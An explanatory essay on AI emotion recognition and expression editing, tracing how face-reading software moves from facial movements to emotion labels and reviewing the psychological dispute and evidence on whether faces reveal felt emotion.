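# Emotion recognition and expression editing by AI: what the dispute over reading emotion from faces implies

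## What emotion recognition and expression editing systems do

Emotion recognition systems assign an emotion to a person based on a photograph, a video or some other record of the body, such as a voice recording. Most analyze the face. Expression editing systems change the expression on a face, for example by altering a photograph of a person who looks bored so that they smile. Both depend on a link between how a face moves and what the person feels, which psychologists have debated for decades.

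Much of the vocabulary below comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the psychological research. The review argues for one side of the dispute, but its terms are meant to let people describe a face without taking a side.

### Five claims about one photograph

Suppose a company films its job interviews, and one frame shows an applicant frowning. Software could print any of these statements under the picture:

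1. She has lowered her brows (the movement claim).
2. This is a frown (the configuration claim).
3. People who look at the picture would call it anger (the perceived-emotion claim).
4. She is angry (the felt-emotion claim).
5. She will be difficult to work with (the prediction claim).

People tend to move from each of these to the next, but each step needs its own evidence. Identifying the movement requires a close look at the face, preferably alongside another picture of the same face at rest, since some people's brows sit low all day. Identifying the configuration requires a rule about which movements make up a frown, and a check that they occur together. To establish the perceived emotion, a researcher can show the picture to a group of people and ask what emotion they see, without consulting the applicant. Establishing the felt emotion requires asking her or finding out about her state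 in some other way. To test the prediction, the company would have to hire her and many others, both frowning and not, and ask their colleagues about them some months later.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A program could detect lowered brows without error, and its developers would still not know whether a job applicant was angry, because she might be concentrating or have a lamp shining in her eyes. Twenty observers could all label her face "angry" when she is straining to hear the question over a bad connection. Even if she is furious, it might be about a cancelled train, and she could still be easy to work with.

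### Movements, action units and configurations

A facial movement is a visible change that the muscles of the face produce, described without interpreting what it means. Healthy people have 34 groups of facial muscles, 17 on each side, which shift the features and fold the skin when they contract. Electrodes can measure these contractions directly, including ones too slight to see, but few people would wear them in settings such as a job interview, so most researchers rely on visible movements.

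The standard system for recording visible facial movements is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, and revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. Erika Rosenberg's *FACS Background* describes it as a comprehensive system, based on anatomy, for coding all visible facial behaviour. The manual is 527 pages long, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System* page.

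FACS breaks a face down into action units, which are elementary movements with numbers. Each one corresponds to a muscle, or a group of muscles, whose contraction makes a distinct visible difference:

- Action unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows. The inner part of the frontalis, the forehead muscle, does this.
- Action unit 4 lowers the brows and draws them together, mostly through the corrugator muscle.
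- Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, through the zygomaticus major, the main muscle of a smile.

Nine action units cover the upper face and 18 cover the lower face, with further codes for the head, the eyes and behaviours such as swallowing. After many weeks of training, human coders record which action units are present in a photograph or video and how strong each one is, from A (a trace) to E (the maximum for that person). A coder might record the applicant's face as 4C, a marked lowering of the brows, and nothing more.

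FACS describes only facial movements by design, and it contains no emotion words, as the review *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* explains. Inferring emotions from action units requires a separate resource, such as EMFACS, which lists the combinations that its developers associate with each emotion. Software output such as "action unit 4, strength C" therefore describes only a facial movement and its strength.

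A facial configuration is a set of movements that occur together. Barrett and colleagues give the EMFACS code for anger as action units 4, 5, 7 and 23: lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Lowered brows alone don't settle which configuration a face shows, because action unit 4 also turns up in the combinations that researchers have proposed for other states. The proposed sadness face has it, along with raised inner brows and lowered lip corners. A chart by Keltner and colleagues, which Barrett and colleagues reprint, includes it for fear, pain and confusion as well. (The confusion face in that chart is lowered brows, tightened lids and a tilt of the head, which must describe a fair number of people in job interviews.)

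Many English speakers use "frown" for an expression of the brows, while North Americans often mean a downturned mouth. Barrett and colleagues call the face that people associate with anger a "scowl" and the one that people associate with sadness a "frown". The applicant's frown involves the brows, so it is closer to what they call a scowl.

The word "expression" can also mislead. Barrett and colleagues use "facial expression" only when someone has inferred that a facial configuration expresses an inner state. Engineers use it more loosely, often for any labeled arrangement of the face.

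### Emotion categories, and whose emotion it is

An emotion category is a named kind of emotion, such as anger or fear, that covers many different occasions. A driver's anger at a cyclist and a daughter's anger at her father's doctors may differ in how they feel, what the body does and what the person does next. Theorists disagree about how much such occasions have in common, including whether they share a typical facial expression.

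Some researchers and software describe emotion with two scales instead of categories. Valence is how pleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is; together they describe what psychologists call affect. Programs usually score both from −1 to 1. A valence of −0.6 with an arousal of 0.7 fits anger and fear equally well, so these two scores alone are a less specific claim about a person's emotion than the label "angry".

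A label such as "anger" or a score such as valence can refer to felt emotion, which is the state the person is in, or to perceived emotion, which is the emotion observers judge the face to show. The label or score alone does not indicate which.

Claims about perceived emotion and claims about felt emotion need different tests. If 18 out of 20 observers look at the applicant and answer "angry", the 90% agreement directly measures what those observers perceive when asked that question. Their answer is still a guess about what she feels. Barrett and colleagues distinguish agreement from accuracy for this reason, since accuracy requires a check that doesn't depend on the observers' judgement.

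It is hard to check what emotion someone feels. Researchers most often ask the person, but people sometimes don't notice their own emotions or can't put them into words. Researchers may also measure heart rate, sweating or brain activity, or set up a situation that ought to provoke the emotion (an electric shock, for fear) and assume that it did. All of these methods involve human judgement. A machine can record that the applicant's skin has become more conductive, but a person has to decide whether this amounts to anger.

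Going from the face to the feeling is what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, because it runs from an effect back to its supposed cause. In symbols, the felt-emotion claim rests on

p(anger | scowl),

the probability that a person is angry given that she is scowling. It is easy to confuse this with p(scowl | anger), which is how often angry people scowl. A developer who knows only how often angry people scowl can't work out the probability that a scowling person is angry. For that, the developer also needs to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry, and how common anger is in the setting where the camera hangs.

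### How a recognition system gets to a label

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that shows the usual steps. First, a face detector finds the face in the image, draws a box around it and aligns it. Then a second network locates the landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. For each landmark, it produces a heatmap, in effect a probability for every position in the image, from which the program calculates the landmark's coordinates.

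Meanwhile a feature extractor turns the aligned face into a long list of numbers. Its developers started from a network that others had trained to identify people in photographs, and they use the output of its last hidden layer as the list. The program joins the landmarks to this list and passes the result to three separate modules, one to detect action units, one to estimate where the eyes are looking, and one to name an emotion.

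The emotion module is a single layer of weighted sums that outputs one of eight emotions. The usual eight in this field are neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust and contempt.

To train such a layer, engineers show it labelled photographs and adjust the weights so that the labelled category gets a higher probability. Hu and colleagues soften the target slightly, using a technique called label smoothing. With C categories and a smoothing factor α, the target is (1 − α) + α/C for the labelled category and α/C for every other category. With eight categories and an α of 0.1, a photograph labelled "anger" would have a target of 0.9125 for anger and 0.0125 for each of the other seven. Hu and colleagues also give rare categories extra weight, so that the network can't do well just by always predicting "happiness".

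So if the system gives the applicant 0.8 for anger, the score is the network's estimate of how likely her picture would be to carry the label "anger" if it belonged to the training collection. Which of the five claims the score bears on depends on who attached the labels and what question they were answering. Sellers have sometimes claimed more than this. According to Barrett and colleagues, Microsoft promised in 2018 that its Emotion API would detect what a person was feeling. The software returned a confidence score for each of eight categories.

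In OpenFace 3.0, the action unit module and the emotion module work separately from the same summary of the face. The emotion module doesn't take the detected action units as input, so the software doesn't first detect lowered brows and then infer anger from them. A user who sees "action unit 4" (lowered brows) and "anger" side by side on the screen may well mistake the first for the program's reason for the second.

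Engineers treat detecting action units as a separate task. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) defines it as either deciding whether each unit is present or estimating its strength. Newer toolkits combine it with much more ambitious outputs. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that detects 18 action units, sorts a still photograph into one of the eight categories above, and sorts a two-second clip into one of eleven, adding anxiety, helplessness and disappointment. The program also estimates valence, arousal, pain and the severity of depression. From 15 seconds of video, it scores a person from 0 to 1 on five personality traits, including agreeableness, which an employer could use to judge who will be difficult to work with.

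Wu and colleagues distinguish "apparent" personality, the traits observers attribute to someone, from "real" personality, and they offer the real-personality function for research only. This parallels the distinction between perceived and felt emotion. They don't make a similar distinction for the eight expression categories, which they class with action units as observable behaviour. But anger isn't observable in the way a lowered brow is, because labelling an expression as anger depends at least on observers who would use the word.

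Their toolkit can also work in the opposite direction, from expression to action units. When a user switches on several functions at once, the program may use one function's prediction to refine another's, including using the predicted expression to refine the detection of action units. The output "brow lowerer: present" may then depend partly on the output "anger". If the user cites the lowered brows as independent support for the anger label, the argument is circular.

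### Asking a general model in words

A vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a general system that answers questions about pictures and needs no layer dedicated to emotions. It converts the image into a series of numerical vectors, places them alongside the words of the question, and generates an answer piece by piece.

With these models, the user's wording determines what kind of claim is requested. "What are her eyebrows doing?" is about movement, "How would most people describe her expression?" is about perceived emotion, and "How does she feel?" is about felt emotion. An employer can also type "Would she be hard to work with?" and quite possibly get a fluent paragraph in reply. The answers can also blur perceived and felt emotion, since "she looks angry" and "she is angry" differ by only one verb.

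*Reading Smiles* (2025) used such models as emotion classifiers by asking them to name the emotion in a face. The prompt for GPT-4o was longer than the others and asked for the emotion, for physical details such as eyebrow position, eye openness and whether the teeth showed, and for valence and arousal scores. A single reply therefore combined claims about facial movement with an emotion label.

*Facial-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to write out its reasoning from action units to an emotion label. The question in its examples is "What emotions do you perceive in this face?", which, read literally, asks for a perceived emotion. In one example, the model's output describes one corner of the mouth as higher than the other, assigns this to action unit 14, describes the rest of the face as relaxed, and labels the expression contemptuous. The text alone doesn't show whether these steps match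 the computation that produced the label.

In expression editing, a user requests an emotion ("make her look friendly") or a movement (raise the lip corners), and the software generates new pixels that show the same person with that expression. Viewers can make all five claims about the edited picture, including the false claim that she moved her face that way.

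## What theories of emotion say a face can show

If the software correctly detects that the job applicant has lowered her brows, whether that is evidence of anger depends on why people lower their brows, which psychologists dispute. Basic emotion theorists think some emotions evolved with characteristic expressions, so a scowl is at least a clue to anger. Constructionists think "anger" covers very varied episodes that share no particular facial expression. Supporters of the behavioural ecology view think a scowl is a way of influencing other people, and that psychologists should stop trying to trace it to an emotion.

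### Basic emotion theory

In the best-known version, from 1972, Ekman proposed that people inherit a "facial affect program", a brain mechanism that responds to certain events by sending a set pattern of commands to the facial muscles. He originally listed six patterns, for happiness, sadness, anger (the scowl), fear, surprise and disgust.

Ekman didn't expect to see these patterns all the time, because he thought people also learn display rules, which are conventions about who may show which feelings to whom. A waiter who is furious with a customer may smile because his job requires it. On Ekman's account, the program still triggers a scowl, but the learned rule weakens, hides or replaces it before it reaches the face, though traces of it sometimes show.

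Ekman's theory predicts that angry people scowl unless a display rule intervenes. Later basic emotion theorists make weaker predictions. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, still hold that expressions are brief, coherent patterns that go with distinct experiences, are to some degree universal, and have precursors in other mammals. But they reject a one-to-one match between an emotion and a set of movements. Embarrassed people mostly look down, lower their heads and smile awkwardly, but some touch their faces and others shrug. Keltner and Cordaro call these links probabilistic, meaning that embarrassment makes each behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

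Keltner and Cordaro also consider the voice, posture, gaze and touch. In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), an exchange between supporters of rival theories, they say that people can convey gratitude by touch but not with any distinct facial expression. Software that analyzes only faces would therefore miss gratitude even if Keltner and Cordaro are right.

In the same exchange they put the correlation between the predicted facial movements and people's reports of the emotion at roughly 0.25 to 0.40. Squaring these figures shows that each measure accounts for about 6% to 16% of the variation in the other. Keltner and Cordaro attribute part of the weak correlation to the studies' methods, because people often report their emotions some time after feeling them, and laboratory situations seldom resemble the ones that usually provoke fear or anger.

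Keltner has also worked with Alan Cowen, who wants to derive categories of emotion from large collections of data instead of starting with six. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, an essay for the online magazine Emotion Researcher, Cowen proposes mapping how expressions, experiences and emotion words relate to one another, to find out how many kinds of emotion there are and whether sharp boundaries separate them. According to a summary on the website of Hume AI, the company Cowen founded, Keltner, Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks conclude that there are more than 20 kinds, which blend together.

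Under these newer versions, the applicant's scowl makes it somewhat more likely that she is angry, and how much more likely depends on her and the situation. The scowl also makes some other states more likely. When Cordaro asked people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to express 22 emotions without words, they generally furrowed their brows to show confusion as well as anger.

A basic emotion theorist could therefore accept using the software to make claims about movement, configuration and perceived emotion, along with a hedged claim about felt emotion, such as "she is more likely to be angry than if her brows were relaxed". The theory does not support the claim that she will be difficult to work with, because it concerns brief states.

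Ekman's version would be doubtful if people who were angry, alone and free to scowl usually didn't scowl, or if they scowled about as often in other states. The newer versions are harder to refute because they require only a weak association between emotion and expression, but a weak association is of little use to an engineer.

### Display rules and blends

Basic emotion theorists have two older explanations for why the predicted facial expression doesn't appear. In *Inside-Out*, Crivelli and Fridlund (2019) call them "escape clauses".

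Display rules are the more important of the two. As evidence for them, researchers usually cite Friesen's 1972 doctoral dissertation, which compared American and Japanese students watching stressful films. The students watched alone, then with an experimenter present, and finally during a replay while an interviewer questioned them. For years Ekman described the results as a contrast between two conditions, saying that the two groups made the same faces in private but that the Japanese students covered their negative expressions with smiles in company.

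According to Crivelli and Fridlund, that difference appeared only during the interview, and the two groups' faces were similar when the experimenter simply watched along. Ekman acknowledged the extra condition in 2017 and suggested that the similarity was further evidence that expressions are universal. (Crivelli and Fridlund, who are not neutral in this dispute, say he still got the order of the conditions wrong.) Ekman may have a point about universality, but the experiment was supposed to show that display rules affect expressions in company. They apparently made no difference in one of its two social conditions, and nobody had said in advance which one that would be.

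In 1997 Ekman suggested that some people follow display rules even when they are alone, either from habit or because they imagine how others would react. This is plausible, but it removes the one setting in which researchers could expect to see the unmodified expression. They can now count an angry person's scowl as support for the theory and attribute the absence of a scowl to a display rule.

Display rules could still be a legitimate part of the theory. People do hide anger from their bosses, and a researcher who specifies in advance which people will hide which feelings from whom has made a prediction that can fail. The problem arises when researchers add the rule after seeing the faces.

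Display rules are also a problem for companies that sell emotion recognition software. Few settings have stricter conventions about what to show than a job interview, so if Ekman is right, it is one of the worst places to use the software. An applicant's pleasant expression would be little evidence of whether they are angry.

Ekman's theory can also account for a face that doesn't fit one pattern by treating it as a blend. If a face combines parts of two patterns, such as a scowl and a wrinkled nose, the theory says the person is having two emotions at once or passing from one to the other. Crivelli and Fridlund object that this is circular, because the only evidence for the mixture of emotions is the mixture on the face. People can reason the same way about software. If a classifier trained to choose one label per photograph returns 0.6 for anger and 0.3 for disgust, those scores are probabilities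 for the labels, not amounts of two feelings, but they can be misread as a blend.

### The theory of constructed emotion

In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory, the brain uses concepts learned from past episodes to classify a person's sensations as a case of some emotion. The sensations come from outside (a colleague smirks) and from inside the body, including affect. When the brain classifies them as anger, the person experiences anger. The theory includes no program that makes an angry person scowl. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 article, describes an emotion concept as a population of varied instances. Fear of heights has different features from fear of spiders, and neither is the standard case.

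On this theory, the instances of an emotion category are grouped by the goal they serve, and even that goal changes with the situation. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* gives the example of anger, where the common goal might be to win in a negotiation, to appear powerful under threat, or to be part of the group in a joint effort. An angry negotiator who wants to win may well do better with a friendly face than with a scowl.

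So the theory predicts that an angry person will sometimes scowl and at other times frown, widen their eyes or laugh, and that people will also scowl when they are just concentrating. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* calls this the context-sensitivity hypothesis.

Basic emotion theorists now also predict that faces will vary, so variation alone can't settle the dispute, which is about what causes it. Ekman thinks people would show the same angry face if manners and pretence didn't alter it. Barrett thinks there is no such shared face, because the situation helps to make the expression. It would be strong evidence against her theory if people in many cultures and situations scowled in most episodes of anger and seldom otherwise.

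Barrett's critics can reply that she explains away regularities that would be hard to account for if emotion categories had no core. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance. Cordaro coded more than 5,500 expressions from five countries and, for every emotion he studied, found some sequences of behaviour that recurred in all five.

Constructionists have a decent answer to Cordaro's result. He asked participants to express each emotion, so he recorded how people communicate anger on request, which they may have learned from films, picture books and one another. Crivelli and Fridlund, critics of basic emotion theory, add that a practice can be universal without being biological, as the use of money is.

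People scowl in real anger more often than chance would predict, which is more awkward for constructionists. They can say that people in similar situations, with similar goals and upbringings, will often make similar faces. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* says the theory predicts both convergence and divergence between cultures. Its proponents therefore need to specify in advance where each will occur, or they too can explain away contrary evidence.

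Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) take a middle position in *Don't give up on basic emotions*. They defend basic emotions as scientific categories without claiming that everyday emotion words match those categories. They think some forms of anger could have a biological core, even if the everyday word "anger" covers much more. This would explain both the regularities and the inconsistencies in the evidence. It wouldn't help the software much, since the software uses the everyday words as labels.

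Constructionists can accept the movement claim and the configuration claim. They can also accept the perceived-emotion claim as a fact about how certain observers use their emotion concepts. They reject the felt-emotion claim when it rests on the face alone. *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, an essay arguing Barrett's position, says that emotion AI detects physical signals but not their psychological meaning. People scowl when they have gas, for example, as well as when they are angry. The theory leaves room for narrower systems, such as one that learned how one person's face moves in one kind of situation and checked its guesses with that person, though few employers have that kind of history with an applicant.

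### The behavioural ecology view

Alan Fridlund began as a basic emotion theorist and wrote papers with Ekman. He changed his mind largely because of what biologists were learning about animals. In the 1950s, biologists saw animal displays as reflexes that certain stimuli set off. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* explains that from the 1970s they came to see displays as flexible signals that animals use to negotiate, partly because an animal that kept sending signals that harmed it wouldn't survive for long. A face that automatically revealed its owner's feelings would be a liability in the same way.

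Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, calls facial displays "social tools". In his account, a smile invites someone to play or be friends, a pout asks for protection, and a scowl pushes the other person to back down. He cites a study in which people matched the standard "anger" face to the description "back off or I'll attack" as readily as to the word "anger". He also gives the example of someone who accuses a partner of cheating, shouting with an upturned nose. The display serves to upend the relationship whether the accuser is devastated, disgusted, or relieved, having staged the scene to cover up their own affair.

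On this view, the applicant's scowl depends on who is across the table and what she wants from them, and it may or may not be related to her feelings.

Ekman objected that people also make faces when nobody is there. Fridlund answered that people who are physically alone may not be psychologically alone, because they rehearse interviews, pray, remember conversations and swear at vending machines. He describes scowling at himself while silently telling himself not to screw up, and the applicant could easily be doing the same.

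Fridlund and his colleagues tested the idea that people who are alone make expressions for an imagined audience. They recorded people's smiles in the company of a friend, and also when they were alone but believed that a friend was taking part elsewhere. Even among people sitting alone, smiling varied substantially with how social the situation was. This shows that an imagined audience affects smiling, but it doesn't rule out an effect of feelings. Fridlund's examples of such audiences are also so broad that a defender could find one for any expression made alone. He complains that Ekman never said how to tell when display rules apply to people who are alone, but one could also ask Fridlund how to tell when someone is imagining an audience. Both men ended up saying that people who are alone often behave as if somebody were watching.

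Another objection is that a face can show both an intention and an emotion. If anger involves a readiness to confront someone, then a face that signals this readiness is also some evidence of the anger. Keltner and Cordaro take this view in *Debate*. They agree with Fridlund that signalling intentions matters, but think that intentions and feelings usually go together. Fridlund replies that the word "emotion" is now used so loosely that it fits any theory, and that he knows of no scientific way to confirm whether a person is happy. This seems too strict, since doctors study pain mostly by asking people about it. But he is right that the correlation Keltner and Cordaro assume needs to be measured, and that measuring it requires evidence of the feeling that doesn't come from the face.

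The view would be weakened if people's scowls rose and fell with their anger while their audience and aims stayed the same, or if changing the audience made no difference to their expressions.

On Fridlund's view, software can describe a face's movements and configurations. It can also report what observers would call the expression, with the warning that they might have chosen "back off" just as readily if someone had offered it. It cannot claim that the person feels an emotion, because that claim is untestable. It can make some predictions, because by "intent" Fridlund means the direction an interaction takes, whether or not the person could put it into words. "She is about to challenge the interviewer" is the right type of claim, and further footage could be used to check it. "She will be difficult to work with" goes far beyond the interaction, to other people, other aims and the following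 year.

### What the theories agree on

None of the three camps holds that one face always means one emotion. Barrett and colleagues write that few, if any, emotion scientists think every instance of anger is the same, and they quote Keltner and Cordaro in support. In a 2026 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues conclude that expressions do not directly show a person's internal state and that people regulate them to varying degrees. They rely partly on a review of 49 neuroscience articles, which found that emotional experience and expression do not always occur together.

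In the same issue, Ralph Adolphs, who co-wrote the Barrett review, complicates the term "felt emotion". He suggests that expressions may be largely independent of conscious experience, so that an infant or an animal can be in an emotional state whether or not it feels anything. If he is right, a person's own report does not settle what state she is in. That may help a seller whose software contradicts its subjects, but it also removes the most common way of showing that the software is correct.

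Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the camps are working on different questions. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, sort the claims of the first two theories by the type of biological question they answer, and find that basic emotion theorists concentrate on how emotions evolved. An evolved emotion doesn't need a distinctive facial expression, so even a complete account of how emotions evolved wouldn't settle whether software can read them from faces.

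The researchers agree on a lot, so it is strange that many products assume the opposite. Barrett and colleagues partly blame emotion scientists, who accept in principle that expressions vary but run experiments with one posed face per emotion. They include early papers by two of their own coauthors, Adolphs and Seth Pollak, in this criticism. Engineers can easily find lists that match emotions to faces.

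### The argument for reading emotions, premise by premise

The usual case for emotion recognition is short: faces express emotions, software reads faces, so software reads emotions. It sounds better than it is, because two of its words change their meaning along the way. "Express" can mean that an emotion influences the face, or that an observer can work back from the face to the emotion. "Read" can mean detecting a movement or knowing what it signifies. For the applicant, the full argument would be something like this:

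1. Anger is a definite state, which she is either in or not in.
2. Angry people usually scowl.
3. People who aren't angry seldom scowl.
4. Premises 2 and 3 hold for the people this camera films, in the place where it films them.
5. The software can tell when someone is scowling.
6. So if the software detects a scowl, she is probably angry.

Even this version leaves out how common anger is. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants is angry, and 90% of the angry ones scowl but only 5% of the others do. These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the idea that a scowl reveals anger. Out of 10,000 applicants, 90 angry people and 495 others would scowl, so only about 15% of the scowling applicants would be angry.

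Basic emotion theorists accept premise 1, with some allowance for blends. Ekman's version supports premise 2 only where display rules are weak, which makes premise 4 false in most interviews. Keltner and Cordaro's version replaces "usually" in premise 2 with "more often than other people". Premise 3 is weaker because confused people, among others, also lower their brows. With these changes, the argument supports a conclusion like "the scowl raises the odds of anger a little".

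Constructionists agree that people get angry, but deny that episodes of anger share a physical pattern, so they reject premises 2 and 3 as general rules. They think any regularity holds only for particular kinds of people in particular situations. A seller of emotion recognition would have to establish it for each combination, and could not rely on premise 4 to assume that a pattern found in a laboratory also holds in an office.

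Crivelli and Fridlund object to premise 1. They note that one pair of researchers counted 92 definitions of emotion in English-language experimental psychology alone, and they argue that nobody can test premises 2 and 3 without an agreed definition. They could accept an argument that left out emotion and claimed only that people who scowl at a particular point in a particular kind of conversation tend to do a certain thing next.

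Nobody in the dispute needs to deny premise 5. It is also the only premise that a better face detector would strengthen.

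## How often a facial movement goes with the emotion it is said to show

Psychologists have repeatedly measured how often angry people scowl, mostly in laboratories. They have seldom measured how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which matters just as much to an employer judging whether a scowling applicant is angry.

### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

Barrett and colleagues took their criteria from psychological measurement. Reliability is how often a facial configuration occurs when the emotion is present, so for anger it is p(scowl | anger). They call a rate of 70% to 90% strong evidence that the face expresses the emotion, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak, and treat anything lower as no support. These bands come from research on how often observers pick the expected word for a photograph. They are lenient if the face is to be used as a test, since with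 "moderate" reliability as many as 60% of angry people might not scowl.

Specificity is how rarely the facial configuration occurs without that emotion. Barrett and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a scowl is not specific to anger if it accompanies sadness, confusion or indigestion more often than chance would predict. Reliability means little without specificity. Someone who scowls throughout an experiment on anger, sadness and fear will scowl every time they are angry, but the scowl won't distinguish anger from the other two emotions.

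Generalisability is whether the rates hold across people, cultures and situations. A result from American students watching film clips may not apply in an office, or in a village with little contact with the West. Even if a facial movement did well on all three criteria, researchers would still need to check that the people in the studies were in the state they assumed.

Barrett and colleagues applied these standards to studies of how people move their faces, and reached the following verdicts.

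| People, and how they made the faces | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in the laboratory | weak | unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in everyday settings | weak | unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posing on request | weak to strong | unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, spontaneous | unclear | unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, posing on request | weak to strong | unknown |
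| Newborns, infants and toddlers | unsupported | unsupported |
| People born blind | unsupported to weak | unsupported |

"Unknown" is common because most researchers don't report how often the face appeared without the emotion. The entry for spontaneous faces in remote societies is "unclear" because, as of 2019, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that measured such faces during emotional events.

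### In the laboratory

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or stage an event that should provoke one emotion, then ask them what they felt and code their faces from video. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) collected the results for each emotion in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*. They give most weight to correlations within one person, which show whether someone's face moves more when the feeling is stronger.

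| Emotion | Share of people who showed the predicted face | Correlation within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at a single joke; 90% smiled or laughed at an unexpected funny event | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other positive emotions | no figures | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Surprise | full face: 0% to 7.6% | 0.46 |
| Disgust | wrinkled nose: 36% during a horror film | 0.20 to 0.35 from video; 0.04 from electrodes |
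| Sadness | no figures | mostly 0.10 to 0.40; 0.74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% of children whom another child had cheated out of a prize | 0.19 |
| Fear | full face: 0% during a frightening film; part of it: 18% | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Amusement goes with its expected facial movement more often than other emotions do. In one experiment, every participant gave a full smile, with raised cheeks, when the experimenter clowned around. A program that counts smiles at a comedy screening therefore has a decent basis for judging amusement. Many theorists, however, don't regard amusement as a typical emotion.

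The link is weaker for surprise. In one study, people walked out of the laboratory into an unfamiliar room, and only 21% to 33% of them showed any given part of the surprise face, depending on the condition and the movement. Most of the evidence on sadness, anger and fear is thin. The within-person figures for anger and fear come from a single experiment in which people imagined upsetting scenes while electrodes recorded their brow muscles.

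Reisenzein and colleagues concluded that neither of the explanations a basic emotion theorist might offer, that participants felt too little or that they hid what they felt, seems to account for the gap. Strong emotion doesn't guarantee the expected expression. Among people with a severe fear of spiders, only 33% showed any part of the fear face as they approached one.

Studies of infants can test whether faces fail to match emotions because people hide their feelings, since babies can't put on a polite face. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry. The predicted anger face appeared 24% of the time, while 54% of the infants made the movements of the surprise face and 25% those of the joy face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. These results seem to count against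 both the reliability and the specificity of the expressions, though one-year-olds can't report what they felt, and some may have found the stranger funny.

### Averaging the experiments

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three meta-analyses, or statistical averages over many studies, covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The strictest analysis included only studies that had used FACS to look for the full predicted expression, which accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time on average. Counting partial expressions as well raised the figure to 23%. The average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied considerably between samples.

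Barrett and colleagues relied on an earlier version of this work, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. The average rate was 19%, and no emotion had a rate above 25%.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the 2021 numbers. They point out that the association is large for psychology, up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had reported in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out amusement, and studies that compared different moments in the same person's experience, from their main analysis of happiness.

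The objection about those studies is fair, since Reisenzein and colleagues consider them the most informative kind. Including them, and amusement, would raise the figure for smiling a good deal. It would probably raise the figures for anger and fear less, where the within-person correlations are at most 0.19. The two sides seem to use "reliably" differently. Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is robustly above zero, while Barrett and colleagues mean that the face usually appears when the emotion does. An expression that is missing from three episodes out of four can be reliable in the first sense but not in the second.

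The rates also depend on how researchers count. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched the scene in *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson's character comes after his wife with an axe. Of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust, one showed the predicted face. None of the 11 who reported surprise showed the predicted face, but both who reported fear did. Reisenzein and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment, but they count 22 viewers whose main emotion was disgust, eight of whom wrinkled their noses. The rate for disgust is therefore 7% or 36%, depending on which viewers are counted as disgusted and how much of the face has to move.

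### Faces made on request

People come much closer to the predicted faces when researchers ask them to pose. In the most famous case, Ekman read short stories to members of the Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, reports that Americans recognised the poses with high accuracy, but Barrett and colleagues give less impressive details. Thirty-four American students watched videotapes of nine people and picked one of six emotion words for each pose. They chose the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones and 46% of the disgusted ones. The figures for surprise and fear were 27% and 18%, no better than guessing.

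Barrett and colleagues also compare two later studies of posed expressions, a study of students in Canada and Gabon and Cordaro's study of five countries. Poses for anger, fear and surprise had moderate to strong reliability, while those for disgust and sadness were less reliable. Durán and Fernández-Dols found nearly the reverse for spontaneous faces, with disgust ranked highest and surprise lowest. If poses were a good guide to what people do when they feel something, the two rankings should match.

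A facial movement might not go with the emotion it is said to show, for a physical reason. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, explain that two systems of nerves control the face, one that acts involuntarily when people feel an emotion and one that people use deliberately. After some kinds of neurological damage, a patient can smile on request but doesn't smile at something pleasant. Other patients have the opposite problem. In healthy people the two systems work together, so a face that shows only the emotion is rare.

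*Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* compared the expressions people can make with those they make when acting out an emotion. Japanese participants produced all the standard expressions recognisably when copying photographs. When they acted out scenarios instead, the predicted faces appeared clearly only for happiness and surprise, although the participants were evidently physically able to make the others.

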